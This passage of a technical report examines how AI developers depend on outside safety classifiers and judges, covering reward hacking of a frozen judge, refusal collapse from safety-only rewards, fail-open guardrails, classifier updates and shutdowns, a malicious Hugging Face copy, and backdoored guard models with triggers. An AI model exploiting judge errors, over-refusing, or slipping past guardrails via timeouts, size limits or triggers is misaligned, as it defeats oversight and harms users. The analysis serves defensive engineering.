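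GRPO usually scores new answers at every step, so it would largely avoid the problem of stored rewards, but early and late answers would still be scored on different scales. For similar reasons, *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained language models for chemistry, kept its judge frozen throughout.

### Why a stable judge is not enough

A frozen judge makes the same errors throughout training, so the model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1 percent of harmful answers, all of which begin with a safety warning. When the model writes one of these, it earns a higher reward than the other harmful answers in its group, and training makes such openings more common. After many steps, most of the model's harmful answers may begin with a warning, and the judge would wrongly pass most of them. A canary set would not detect this, because the judge still gives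 the same texts the same scores.

A model can also exploit a reward when the judge makes no mistakes. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers became much shorter. The model had learned to refuse, and even declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football. The moderation service correctly rated refusals as harmless, but the reward didn't measure whether answers were helpful. Adding harmless prompts and rewarding helpful answers to them reduced the problem.

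The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives figures for the same effect. Alibaba's Qwen team used its own guard model, so the classifier was not external, but the mechanism is the same. The team used two rewards. The first was 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both the reasoning and the answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The second also considered refusals and a separate model's helpfulness score, and was capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The team measured the results with two other judges to avoid rewarding and grading the model with the same tool.

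| Qwen3-4B, answering without written reasoning | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Combined reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The refusal rate exposed the problem, but a second safety judge would not have, because both judges gave the safety-only model almost perfect scores. The judges also differed by more than 11 points on the model trained with the combined reward, so a developer could report a large change in safety by switching judges without retraining the model.

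Models sometimes exploit a judge's errors. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained models to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent, reports that the models hacked the reward by praising themselves. Part of the reward came from a rule-based check of correctness, which the judge's biases could not affect. Safety training has fewer such checks, because no simple rule can determine whether an answer is harmful.

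Testing a model with other evaluators can show whether its improvement extends beyond the judge that supplied the reward. Chen and colleagues trained with rewards from ArmoRM, then used other evaluators to measure one model's average safety error, which counts both harmful answers and needless refusals. The error fell from about 20 percent to 1.88 percent with Llama Guard 3, 2.10 percent with GPT-6 and 1.94 percent with human annotators, so the improvement evidently extended beyond ArmoRM.

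Updating the judge can improve the reward signal even in the middle of a training run. If a new version recognised the trick with the safety warning, the model's rewards would suddenly fall. A developer who saw only the fall might go back to the old version, and training would start rewarding the trick again.

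## Deployment guardrails run on a supplier's classifier

A training run stops using its classifier when the run ends, but a deployed product's guardrail calls its classifier on every message. If the supplier hosts that classifier, an update affects all of the product's users at once. The developer can compare the old and new versions beforehand only if the supplier offers both for a while.

### One request, step by step

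Suppose a student asks a homework app how soldiers made explosives in the First World War. The app sends the question to a classifier. If the question passes, a language model answers it. The student sees the answer only if it also passes a classifier's check.

Suppliers arrange these steps differently. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both checks itself. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the app receives an error if the filter flags the question. If the filter flags the answer, the app usually receives no text, only a label showing that the answer was filtered. Google Cloud's Model Armor also screens a question before Google's Gemini model receives it, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. But with OpenAI's combined call, the model answers even a question with high harm scores, and the app's own code has to withhold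 the answer.

Many apps display an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the second check harder. Azure passes on each segment until the filter finds something harmful, so the student may read half an answer before it stops. OpenAI sends its scores only when the answer is complete. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs an AI Gateway that passes requests on to models. It holds back the whole answer until it has checked it if the app uses the gateway's own address. If the app instead uses Cloudflare's general programming interface, the student gets the full answer whatever the check finds, and Cloudflare only logs the result, according to its *Usage considerations*. A developer who switched from the first to the second would stop blocking harmful answers without changing the guardrail's settings.

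An app can also send a flagged message to another model instead of blocking it. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company statement that cybersecurity checks had rerouted some users of its coding tool away from GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI planned to notify users of the rerouting but had not yet added the notifications.

The mildest option is to log the message and let it through. This is the default when a Google Cloud customer turns on project-wide screening for Gemini with the standard command. Customers who keep this default have to enable logging separately to see what the filter found.

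### A threshold on a changing score

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a verdict, called `flagged`, and a score for each category. Developers can follow the verdict or set their own thresholds. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the endpoint classifies it as violent but not graphically violent. A museum that accepts violence in historical pictures might set its own threshold of 0.3 for graphic violence, in which case its app would block the frame.

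Suppose OpenAI upgrades the model and the frame now scores 0.25 for graphic violence. The museum's app would show it, because the score is below the app's unchanged threshold of 0.3. If OpenAI adjusted its own cut-offs to suit the new model, its verdicts might hardly change, and only customers with custom thresholds would notice. That may be why OpenAI addresses its warning about recalibration to developers who build policies on the scores.

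Published accuracy figures may not reflect score changes that break a developer's filter. OpenAI's information sheet for developers reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 if the classifier ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. The area is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a new version halved every score. But a developer who blocked everything above 0.5 would no longer block anything.

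To recalibrate, a developer needs texts that people have labelled. Suppose 100 of the texts are harmful and the old version caught 90 of them at a threshold of 0.3. If the new version catches only 70 at that threshold, the developer can lower it until the new version catches 90, then count how many harmless texts are blocked. That number may be higher or lower than with the old version, because the new one may rank the texts in a different order.

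Even without an upgrade, a score of 0 can be misleading, because seven of the 13 categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text. If an app sends an image alone, the endpoint returns 0 for these categories, and a developer who reads 0 as "safe" would conclude that a hateful picture is harmless. If OpenAI extended the hate category to images, an app's existing rule for hate scores could start blocking pictures for the first time.

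OpenAI has the right to change the model behind `omni-moderation-latest`, but the evidence suggests that it rarely does. The information sheet of 2 June 2026 still describes the snapshot `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, by then more than 20 months old, as OpenAI's moderation model. The alias had therefore probably pointed to the same model throughout, though the sheet does not confirm this. Dai and colleagues also found no change when they rescored inputs through an older OpenAI alias.

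In the guide's example, the response names the model only by its alias, so a developer could not tell from a log of responses which snapshot produced a verdict. A developer who needs to know should request a specific snapshot by name.

### Three reports from Azure customers

Azure's filter rates text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft, it blocks medium and high by default. Customers can choose which levels to block, but Microsoft's classifiers assign the levels. On Microsoft's support forum, three customers have described sudden changes in filtering.

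*Updates to content filtering?* (Donoher, 2025) describes a product that used GPT-4 on Azure to turn incident reports into structured data. The reports included descriptions of injuries. In July 2025, the content filter began flagging one prompt as possible self-harm about 60 percent of the time. When Donoher returned to the problem in mid-August, the same prompt passed consistently, although the model and filter settings had not changed.

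Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each attempt still had a 60 percent chance of failing, five in a row would succeed only about 1 percent of the time. Donoher does not say how many attempts were made, and offers only the code 200, which marks a completed request, as evidence of success. Azure also returns 200 when it removes a harmful answer, and when the filter breaks down and lets everything through. But a developer would probably notice missing answers, and it seems unlikely that a breakdown lasted through all of Donoher's tests. The report is therefore fairly good evidence that the filter's behaviour changed, but weak evidence of why.

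Amira Bedhiafi, a volunteer moderator from outside Microsoft, replied that the filter had no public changelog and that Microsoft could adjust the classifiers without changing the API version. Bedhiafi was speaking generally and did not confirm an update in July or August. The change was welcome, since an incident report is not a threat of self-harm, but Donoher worried that another "stealth" change could bring the errors back.

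The second report, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026), is weaker. Lee wrote on behalf of LG Electronics that the filter had blocked two Korean questions as highly violent but now rated them low and let them through. One asked for the latest technology news and the other for news about Yemen. LG had not changed its filter settings, and Lee asked whether the filter had improved, deteriorated or suffered a temporary fault.

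A Microsoft moderator closed the case a week later, after sharing settings that blocked the sensitive prompts and testing them with LG's code. The published reply does not address whether the classifier had changed. Settings determine which levels Azure blocks, so they should not turn a high rating into a low one. But the case involved questions about two default configurations, Default and DefaultV2, and LG may have compared results from different ones. Apps also often send instructions and earlier messages with the latest question, and that text could have produced the original rating. A saved response from before the change would have helped rule this out, but Lee's post does not include one.

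If the rating did fall, the change was probably a correction, because a request for technology news is not violent. But LG could not tell from only two questions whether the filter had become better at recognising harmless questions or more lenient towards everything.

The third report describes a failure rather than a change in how the filter classified content. Khazraie Zamanpour (2026), in *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, wrote that every model began returning that error at about 4 p.m. Pacific time on 31 March. A Microsoft moderator later confirmed that replacing the content filter with a new one had solved the problem, and asked for details so Microsoft could investigate. Microsoft has not published a cause.

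This is the best-documented of the three incidents, because the post gives the exact error and start time, and a Microsoft moderator acknowledged the fix. But the post contains no evidence that a classifier changed. Azure rejected the customer's filter policy, the stored settings that determine what the filter blocks, so requests failed regardless of the classifier's verdict.

The reports also differ in how quickly the customers noticed. Khazraie Zamanpour posted within about an hour, because nothing worked. Donoher learned that the filter had become more lenient only by returning to an old problem weeks later. Customers may take even longer to notice that a filter has started letting harmful messages through, because the people who send those messages have no reason to complain.

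### When the classifier gives no answer

A guardrail fails open if it lets messages through when the classifier gives no answer, and fails closed if it blocks them. Suppose an app receives 10,000 messages during a classifier outage, and 100 of them are harmful. A guardrail that fails open lets all 100 reach the model unchecked, though the model may refuse some. One that fails closed blocks those 100 but also blocks the 9,900 harmless messages.

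Cloudflare customers can choose to block, flag or ignore each category of harm, and these settings determine what happens when the classifier does not respond. If at least one category is set to block, Cloudflare blocks the request. If the customer only flags harmful content, the request goes ahead unchecked. A site that blocks messages about weapons and only flags everything else would therefore lose its whole chatbot during an outage, because Cloudflare cannot tell which messages are about weapons.

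Azure's filter fails open. If it is down or takes too long, the app gets a normal answer with an error message where the filter's results would usually be. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. Google Cloud likewise skips Model Armor if it is unreachable, has an internal error or is unavailable in the region. Google acknowledges that prompts and answers can occasionally go unscreened. Mistakes in the customer's configuration, such as missing permissions, still produce an error in blocking mode.

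Failing open, or letting messages through when the filter fails, keeps a product running, which matters for something like a hospital's appointment assistant. But it also gives an attacker a reason to make the check fail, perhaps with a message that takes the filter too long to process. Size limits can also let content through unchecked, even when the filter is working as designed. Model Armor has skipped files and text larger than 4 megabytes since September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. A developer can keep such content out by rejecting anything too large to check.

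With OpenAI's combined call, the developer's code determines whether a failed check blocks the model's answer. If a check fails, the field that normally contains the scores contains an error instead, and the answer still arrives. The sample code in OpenAI's guide looks for this error first and stops if it finds one, so it fails closed. Code that skips this step could fail open by accident. In JavaScript, reading the missing `flagged` field returns an undefined value, which an ordinary if-test treats as "not flagged". The equivalent mistake in Python would normally crash the program instead.

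OpenAI has confirmed outages of this kind. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) describes a partial outage that lasted more than 36 hours, from 1 to 2 November. An earlier incident, on 9 April, lasted less than an hour, according to OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025). Neither notice gives the share of requests that failed. Retrying may be enough if only a few requests fail, but an app that retries every failed check adds load to a service that is already failing.

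Customers who stay on an older model keep its judgments, but an upgrade can still disrupt their service. In *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, forum users report that when OpenAI deployed its new multimodal model, that model returned server errors and the older text model rejected requests as too frequent. OpenAI does not confirm the cause in the thread, and the new model's stricter request limits may explain some of the errors.

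A classifier can also become unavailable to one customer while it works for everyone else. In *No access to text moderation models*, users of OpenAI's forum describe an error that denied their project access to `text-moderation-007`, an older moderation model. One user was the account's administrator and had placed no restrictions on the key, the password-like code that identifies a customer's program. Another had two identically configured keys, only one of which worked. Some users avoided the error by creating a key in their default project. One fixed it by creating a new project, but the error returned, and the user traced it to service keys, which belong to a program instead of a person.

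The model still existed, and permissions are the most likely cause of the errors. A helper who requested `text-moderation-007` by name got a different error, which suggests that the affected programs had requested an alias or a default and that the model's real name appeared only in the error message. One user could not inspect the request because it came from AnythingLLM, a ready-made desktop program. A decision by the program's developers determined whether that user's messages went through unchecked or not at all.

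### What suppliers let customers fix

Google and Amazon have confirmed changes like those the Azure customers suspected. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Google Cloud announced at least six upgrades or corrections to Model Armor's detection. One, in June 2025, improved the filter against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to take control of a model) and jailbreaks in an eastern US region. An upgraded model for the same filter reached Google's European multi-region three months later, so an app that ran in both places could have given different verdicts on the same message. Google published a dated note for each change, but customers could not choose to keep the old filter.

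On 19 November 2025, Amazon announced an upgrade to the guardrails in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The guardrails come in two tiers, Classic and Standard, and the Standard tier's filters became better at handling computer code "without requiring changes to existing configurations", according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. This is convenient for most customers, but any customer who had carefully tested the old filters on programming questions now had out-of-date tests.

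A numbered version in Bedrock is a snapshot of the customer's own guardrail, according to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*. It preserves settings such as the categories to block and the strength of each filter. AWS promises that the configuration of a version "remains immutable", which protects against a colleague's mistake, but it does not promise that the classifier will classify the same text the same way next year.

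The choice of tier gives customers more control. Amazon introduced the tiers in June 2025, and customers can stay on Classic until they are ready to move. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives one reason to wait: a customer may have tuned thresholds for Classic and not yet tested them on Standard. Those thresholds are for grounding checks, which measure whether a source document supports an answer, but the same reasoning applies to a harm score.

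Amazon's guardrail profiles, which determine the regions that process a request, may offer a further control. *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes them as a means of ["controlling model versioning and future upgrades"]. If a profile does keep the classifier unchanged, it would be close to a snapshot. The November upgrade suggests that customers should confirm this with Amazon before relying on it.

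| Supplier | What a customer can fix | What the supplier can still change | How a customer can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The dated snapshot | The model behind `omni-moderation-latest` | Announcements, or rescoring the same inputs |
| Microsoft | The severity level that Azure blocks | The classifiers that assign the level | No public changelog, according to Bedhiafi |
| Amazon | The guardrail's settings and its tier | The classifiers, at least in the Standard tier | A dated history of the documentation |
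| Cloudflare | The action for each category | The model, currently Llama Guard 3 8B | The documentation names the model |
| Google | A numbered version, until Google retires it | Two filters without version numbers, and the newest numbered version | The version in every response, and a dated history |

Cloudflare reserves the right to update its model but names the one it uses, Llama Guard 3 8B. Anyone can download that model, so a customer could run a copy and compare its classifications with Cloudflare's. The comparison would have to account for Cloudflare splitting long messages into pieces and checking each piece separately.

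Google now has the most detailed terms. Since 25 May 2026, its customers have been able to select a filter version by number or alias, according to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*. The alias Latest gets new filters first. Stable, the default, points to a version that Google has tested for longer. When a new version becomes Stable, the old one becomes Legacy and remains available for 90 days. Every response includes the filter version used, so customers can tell from their logs exactly when a change took effect.

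Google can change the version that its Stable alias points to. On 18 September 2026 it moved the alias to version 3 in most regions, and customers who used the alias switched automatically. These included customers who had never chosen a version, because Stable was the default. Google had first announced the move on 3 August, which left more than six weeks for testing.

Google has changed the filters in numbered versions, although it promises "fixed, unchanged behavior" to customers who select one. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*, Google released version 3 on 25 May and upgraded that version's filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content on 20 July. Version 4 came out on 18 September and got a better detector of prompt injection and jailbreaks on 12 November.

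Google changed both versions while they were labeled Latest, and the history lists no change to version 3 since it became Stable. A version therefore seems to become fixed only when Google promotes it to Stable. A customer who wants consistent verdicts should select a version that is already Stable and record the version number and date of each check. Even then, the version number does not cover the filters for malicious links and sensitive personal data.

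A version number also works only until Google retires that version. Versions 1 and 2 retire on 17 December 2026 in most regions, postponed from 29 November. From then on, if a customer's settings still name a retired version, Model Armor will check messages with the Stable version instead. This keeps the guardrail running, whereas an error would force the app to either let messages through unchecked or block them. It also means a customer who selected version 1 to avoid changes will get version 3 without any request failing. Responses carry a warning at least 30 days in advance, but someone has to read it to learn of the change.

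## Withdrawal and tampering in the supply chain

Unlike an update, a withdrawal leaves users without the classifier, because the supplier stops offering it. In tampering, someone other than the maintainer alters or replaces what users receive.

Users tend to notice a withdrawal at once because their requests fail. On Microsoft's AI platform, for example, any call to a retired model returns a 404 error. Tampering is harder to notice because the classifier still returns scores, and most of them are correct.

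A classifier's withdrawal can go unnoticed if the guardrail fails open, because the app keeps running without checking any messages. A host can also hide a withdrawal by routing requests for the old model to a newer one.

### The closure of Perspective API

At the start of 2026, Jigsaw announced that it would shut down Perspective API. On 8 January, qixils (2026), in *Add Perspective API*, copied Jigsaw's message to its users' group onto GitHub. In it, Jigsaw said that after about a month it would accept no new users and approve no increases in quota, the number of requests a customer may send in a given time. Jigsaw's notice gives February 2026 as the end of usage and quota requests and 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service, though it mentions that Perspective inspired other tools.

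Jigsaw's stated reasons are that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and that its own mission has moved on to new challenges. It gives no figures for the fall in demand. Citing a 2021 Jigsaw source, Hartmann and colleagues put Perspective's peak at 500 million requests a day, while Jigsaw has elsewhere reported almost two billion uses a day. Both figures suggest heavy use, but neither shows whether use was falling by 2026.

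For anyone with a large archive to score, the February deadline mattered more than the December one because developers could not request a larger quota after it. With a quota of ten requests a second, scoring the 5.9 million texts that Hartmann and colleagues scored for their public archive would take about a week, and scoring a corpus of one billion documents would take more than three years.

From January 2027, a news site that still calls Perspective will get no scores, and whether comments appear unchecked will depend on how the site's software handles errors. A developer who has filtered half a corpus with Perspective will be unable to filter the rest the same way. Researchers will also be unable to repeat the training experiments that used 1 minus the Perspective score as a reward. Hartmann and colleagues add that published scores will become impossible to verify, because nobody will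 be able to resubmit a disputed text.

The archive preserves scores only for the texts in its 77 datasets. It contains record identifiers instead of the texts themselves, to comply with the datasets' licences and limit the spread of abusive language. Researchers therefore have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions for each language, its annotation guidelines and its remaining score distributions, as far as ownership permits. If Jigsaw released working model files, users would lose the free service but could still run Perspective themselves. The researchers also suggest that Jigsaw could hand the project to another group. Meta did this in 2022, when it transferred its benchmarking platform Dynabench to MLCommons, a non-profit industry body, instead of shutting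 it down.

Some users of Perspective depend on someone else's software to replace it. The forum program Discourse had an official Perspective plug-in, which could also score a forum's existing posts. After the closure notice, Discourse staff advised forum owners to switch to the company's AI plug-in, which uses general language models and which they described as cheaper and more flexible. A forum that switches has to set its moderation rules again, because a rule such as "hold any comment above 0.8" refers to Perspective's scale.

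### OpenAI's moderation models and older judges

Developers can choose a numbered version to keep a classifier from changing, but the provider can still withdraw it. OpenAI's older text classifier was available as the numbered version `text-moderation-007` and through two aliases, `text-moderation-stable` and `text-moderation-latest`. OpenAI gave notice on 28 April 2025 and shut down all three on 27 October, according to its *Deprecations*.

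OpenAI recommended `omni-moderation` as the replacement. Customers had six months to score the same texts with both models and adjust their thresholds. After that, nobody could compare the two models on new text. The shutdown also made it impossible to repeat Dai and colleagues' test, which found that `text-moderation-latest` still gave the results recorded in July 2024.

Providers withdraw general language models, which developers also use as judges, more often than dedicated moderation models. The table shows how long four OpenAI snapshots were available, counting from the date in each model's name.

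| Snapshot | Date in the name | Shutdown date | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| `o3-2025-04-16` | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

OpenAI does not record which of these models its customers used as judges. The two OpenAI judges in the reward experiments described earlier, GPT-4o mini and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, are not on its retirement list. But a developer who chose the original GPT-5 in August 2025 to grade each new model for safety will be able to use it for only 16 months. Its successor may give different grades even if the developer's new model is no safer than the last one. The developer can measure that difference only by having both judges grade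 the same answers before OpenAI retires the old judge.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons, which could include a serious flaw in a classifier. It does not state which period applies to moderation models, although `text-moderation` got six months. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running longer.

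A judge also depends on its instructions and on the software that runs it, and OpenAI is withdrawing tools for both. In June 2026 it announced that reusable prompts, which let customers store instructions on its platform, would end on 30 November. Its Evals platform, which customers use to test models with automatic graders, was due to close the same day. A team that kept a judge's instructions only on OpenAI's platform had to copy them elsewhere or lose part of its definition of harm, even if the judge model remained available.

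Customers can also lose classifiers that they trained themselves. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models (train them further on their own examples), but the resulting model still runs on OpenAI's computers. When OpenAI retires the underlying model, the customer's version stops working too. The October 2026 shutdown included fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. From 6 January 2027, even active customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform, so they will not be able to rebuild a lost classifier there on a newer model.

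### Hosted copies of Llama Guard

Developers can download Meta's Llama Guard models, but many pay a host to run them. Two hosts withdrew Llama Guard models in 2026. Groq's *Model Deprecation* lists 5 March as the shutdown date for Llama Guard 4 12B, and Together AI's *Deprecations* lists 25 August for the same model. Together AI had removed Llama Guard 2 and the image-reading version of Llama Guard 3 on 25 February, and the text-only Llama Guard 3 8B in December 2025.

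These customers had much less time than users of Perspective or OpenAI's classifier.

| Classifier and supplier | Date of notice | Withdrawal | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, Jigsaw | By 8 January 2026 | 31 December 2026 | About 51 weeks |
| `text-moderation`, OpenAI | 28 April 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 26 weeks |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Groq | 9 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 4 weeks |
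| Llama Guard 4 12B, Groq | 10 February 2026 | 5 March 2026 | Just over 3 weeks |
| Llama Guard 4 12B, Together AI | Not listed | 25 August 2026 | 2 or 3 weeks under its policy |

Groq customers who followed the company's recommendations used three different classifiers within ten months. In May 2025 Groq recommended replacing Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4. The following February it recommended OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which judges messages against a policy that the customer supplies. For this second move, customers had to change the model name in their code and also decide on a policy, which they had 23 days to write and test.

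An open model can remain available elsewhere after one host withdraws it. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, last updated in July 2025, describes another hosted copy, and Cloudflare's gateway uses Llama Guard 3 8B, which both Groq and Together AI have dropped. Customers with suitable hardware can also run the model themselves. Staying with the same host is harder. Together AI rents dedicated machines by the minute for some retired models, but not for any of the Llama Guard models it has withdrawn, though customers can ask to reserve a machine by the month. Its support staff usually cannot restore a retired model for a single account, according to Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ*.

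Hosts sometimes redirect requests to another model before, or instead of, returning errors. When Groq retired Llama 3.1 70B, it redirected requests to Llama 3.3 for about five weeks before letting them fail. Together AI redirects customers to what it considers an upgrade after three days' notice. It promises not to do so if a change in safety policy noticeably affects the model's output, yet it lists "safety tuning" among the changes that can count as an upgrade. A developer who uses the model to judge harm could reasonably disagree with Together AI about whether a change is an upgrade or a change in safety policy.

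None of Together AI's five listed redirects involves a guard model, but some involve models that a developer might use as a judge. Requests for two older versions of DeepSeek-V3 go to DeepSeek-V3.1, but Together AI also lists V3.1 as withdrawn in May 2026, so it is unclear what a request for either older version now returns. Requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters go to one with 14 billion. Redirected requests require no code changes and return no errors, so a developer who missed the email would get no warning that the model had changed.

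### Trusting a name on a model hub

Developers who download a classifier from a public hub such as Hugging Face usually identify it by its name and publisher, and may also rely on its model card (the description that accompanies the files) and its popularity. In May 2026 someone imitated all four in a malicious copy of Privacy Filter, a filtering model from OpenAI. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy had a similar name, a nearly identical model card and a program that installed software for stealing information from Windows computers.

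The fake OpenAI repository reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The article says these figures were almost certainly inflated, so the number of real victims is unknown. The inflation was part of the deception, because a developer might well take so many downloads as a sign that other people had checked the model.

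Nobody altered OpenAI's own files in this case, and a developer who went to OpenAI's page would have received the real model. But someone who steals a publisher's password can replace a file on the publisher's real page without changing its name or address, and a pipeline that downloads the latest file each time it starts would then fetch the altered one.

File formats offer limited protection. Some can contain code that runs when a user opens the model, while others store only the model's numbers. Choosing a numbers-only format removes one way to attack the user's computer, but it would not have protected a user who ran the separate program supplied with the fake Privacy Filter. A numbers-only file can also hold a model that someone deliberately trained to misjudge certain messages.

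After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company checked its published software packages and found them clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises later findings, which also included no unauthorised changes to the software Hugging Face shipped, but notes that this does not prove the intruder was unable to make them. The available evidence therefore suggests that classifiers on the site remained intact. A user who had recorded a file's fingerprint before July could check that file without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

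Customers of a hosted classifier cannot make even this check, because they never receive the file. If an intruder altered the model on the supplier's computers, every customer would get verdicts from the altered model and could examine only the scores. Someone could also substitute a model at an intermediary, as the tests of unofficial resellers showed.

### Poisoned and merely inaccurate classifiers

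Unlike a classifier that is merely inaccurate, a poisoned one makes at least some mistakes that an attacker chose. The attacker can alter the model's weights or slip misleading examples into its training data, so that it behaves normally except when a message contains a particular word or pattern, called a trigger.

Suppose a guard model misses 5 percent of harmful messages, and senders do not know beforehand which ones will get through. An attacker then alters the model to pass any message that contains a certain rare phrase. The attacker can now get every harmful message through by including the phrase. The model still misses 5 percent of other harmful messages, so a developer who tests it on ordinary ones will measure the same rate as before and may conclude that the model has not been tampered with.

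Rescoring old messages is unlikely to help. If the phrase occurs in one ordinary message in a million, the chance that a canary set of 10,000 such messages contains it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

So the developer has about a 1 percent chance of including the phrase. If one message did contain it and the guard's decision changed as a result, churn would be 0.01 percent, which most developers would ignore. Adjusting the threshold would not help much either. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 can make an inaccurate guard stricter, but a poisoned guard could give any message with the phrase a score of 0.

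A poisoned reward model can do more lasting harm, because the main model trained with it may keep the attacker's preferred behaviour after the developer has deleted the reward model. But training can reward only what the main model writes, so extra reward for a behaviour has no effect if the main model never shows it during training. Suppose the poisoned model gives extra reward to answers that recommend an unsafe piece of software, and the main model initially recommends it in 1 percent of its answers to relevant questions. If the main model writes eight answers to each question, the chance that at least one contains the recommendation is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. Over thousands of such questions, training would reward the recommendation hundreds of times, and it would become more common.

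An attacker who has planted a trigger in a training-data filter could add that trigger to documents they want the filter to keep. The developer might then train on text that an untampered version of the filter would have removed, and would see nothing unusual in the overall share of documents removed.

An attacker who discovers an accidental blind spot in a guard can exploit it as reliably as one planted by poisoning. Accidental blind spots are easier to find, however, because developers and researchers can search for them with realistic examples and publish the results, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary test would include. The fake Privacy Filter attacked users' computers, and Hugging Face found no altered models, so neither incident is an example of a poisoned guard or reward model. The danger of poisoning follows from how such models work, but these incidents don't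 show how often it occurs.

### One classifier, many users

When many developers use one classifier, its errors and outages affect them all at once. This is called common failure. For example, if ten apps use the same guard with the same settings, and it misses 5 percent of harmful messages, all ten apps will miss the same messages.

| | Ten guards with independent errors | One guard shared by all ten apps |
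|---|---|---|
| Average number of apps the message gets through | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it gets through at least one | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that it gets through all ten | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The average is the same, but with a shared guard the failures occur together. This makes a shared guard much more useful to someone who wants to post the same abuse on ten sites. Someone who needs only one app to answer a dangerous question has more chances with ten independent guards, but that advantage shrinks if the person can keep rewording the question. Any wording that gets past a shared guard once will work in all ten apps.

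Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Two apps that use the same guard may set different thresholds, and two guards with different names may have been trained on the same labels. Detoxify and the Dolma classifiers, for example, were both trained on Jigsaw's labeled comments.

Nobody appears to have measured how often different developers' safety systems make the same mistakes. The closest measurement is the rescoring of the HELM benchmark, where changes in one classifier altered the toxicity results of 13 out of 37 language models, but it didn't measure failures in finished products. Researchers could measure those failures by sending the same messages to many products and comparing the responses with human judgments. They would also need to know which classifier each product used, which few companies disclose.

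Shared outages are easier to observe. According to Pingoru's *Meta Llama Guard 4 12B went down* (2026), Together AI's hosted copy of Llama Guard 4 12B was down from 11:50 to 12:43 UTC on 13 May 2026. An earlier outage ended on 23 April, according to Pingoru's *Meta Llama Guard 4 12B recovered* (2026). Pingoru rates both outages as minor and does not give the number of customers affected. An outage could stop an app that blocks requests when the classifier is unavailable, while an app that lets requests through could keep running without the classifier's checks.

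Sharing a classifier also has advantages. When the supplier corrects a bias or adds detection of a new slur, every user of the hosted service benefits without doing any work, and a complaint from one large user can improve the service for hundreds of small ones. If ten developers each maintained their own classifier, each would have to find and fix the same fault, and some might never do so.

Hartmann and colleagues warn that if most of Perspective's users move to OpenAI's free moderation endpoint after Perspective ends, they will again depend on a single company's model.

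## Version pinning and testing before an update is accepted

Users who stay with an outside classifier can still control some of the changes that reach them. They can pin a version by configuring the pipeline to use only that version, though some pins protect much better than others. They can then test the next version before switching to it.

### What each kind of pin fixes

An alias keeps only the name in the user's code constant. The model behind it can change and is not guaranteed to be the newest. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user points out that the alias `gpt-4o` still led to an older snapshot six months after a newer one had appeared.

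What a snapshot keeps fixed depends on the supplier's promise. The same thread quotes OpenAI's promise for pinned models: "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Customers can check such a promise only from outside. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply.

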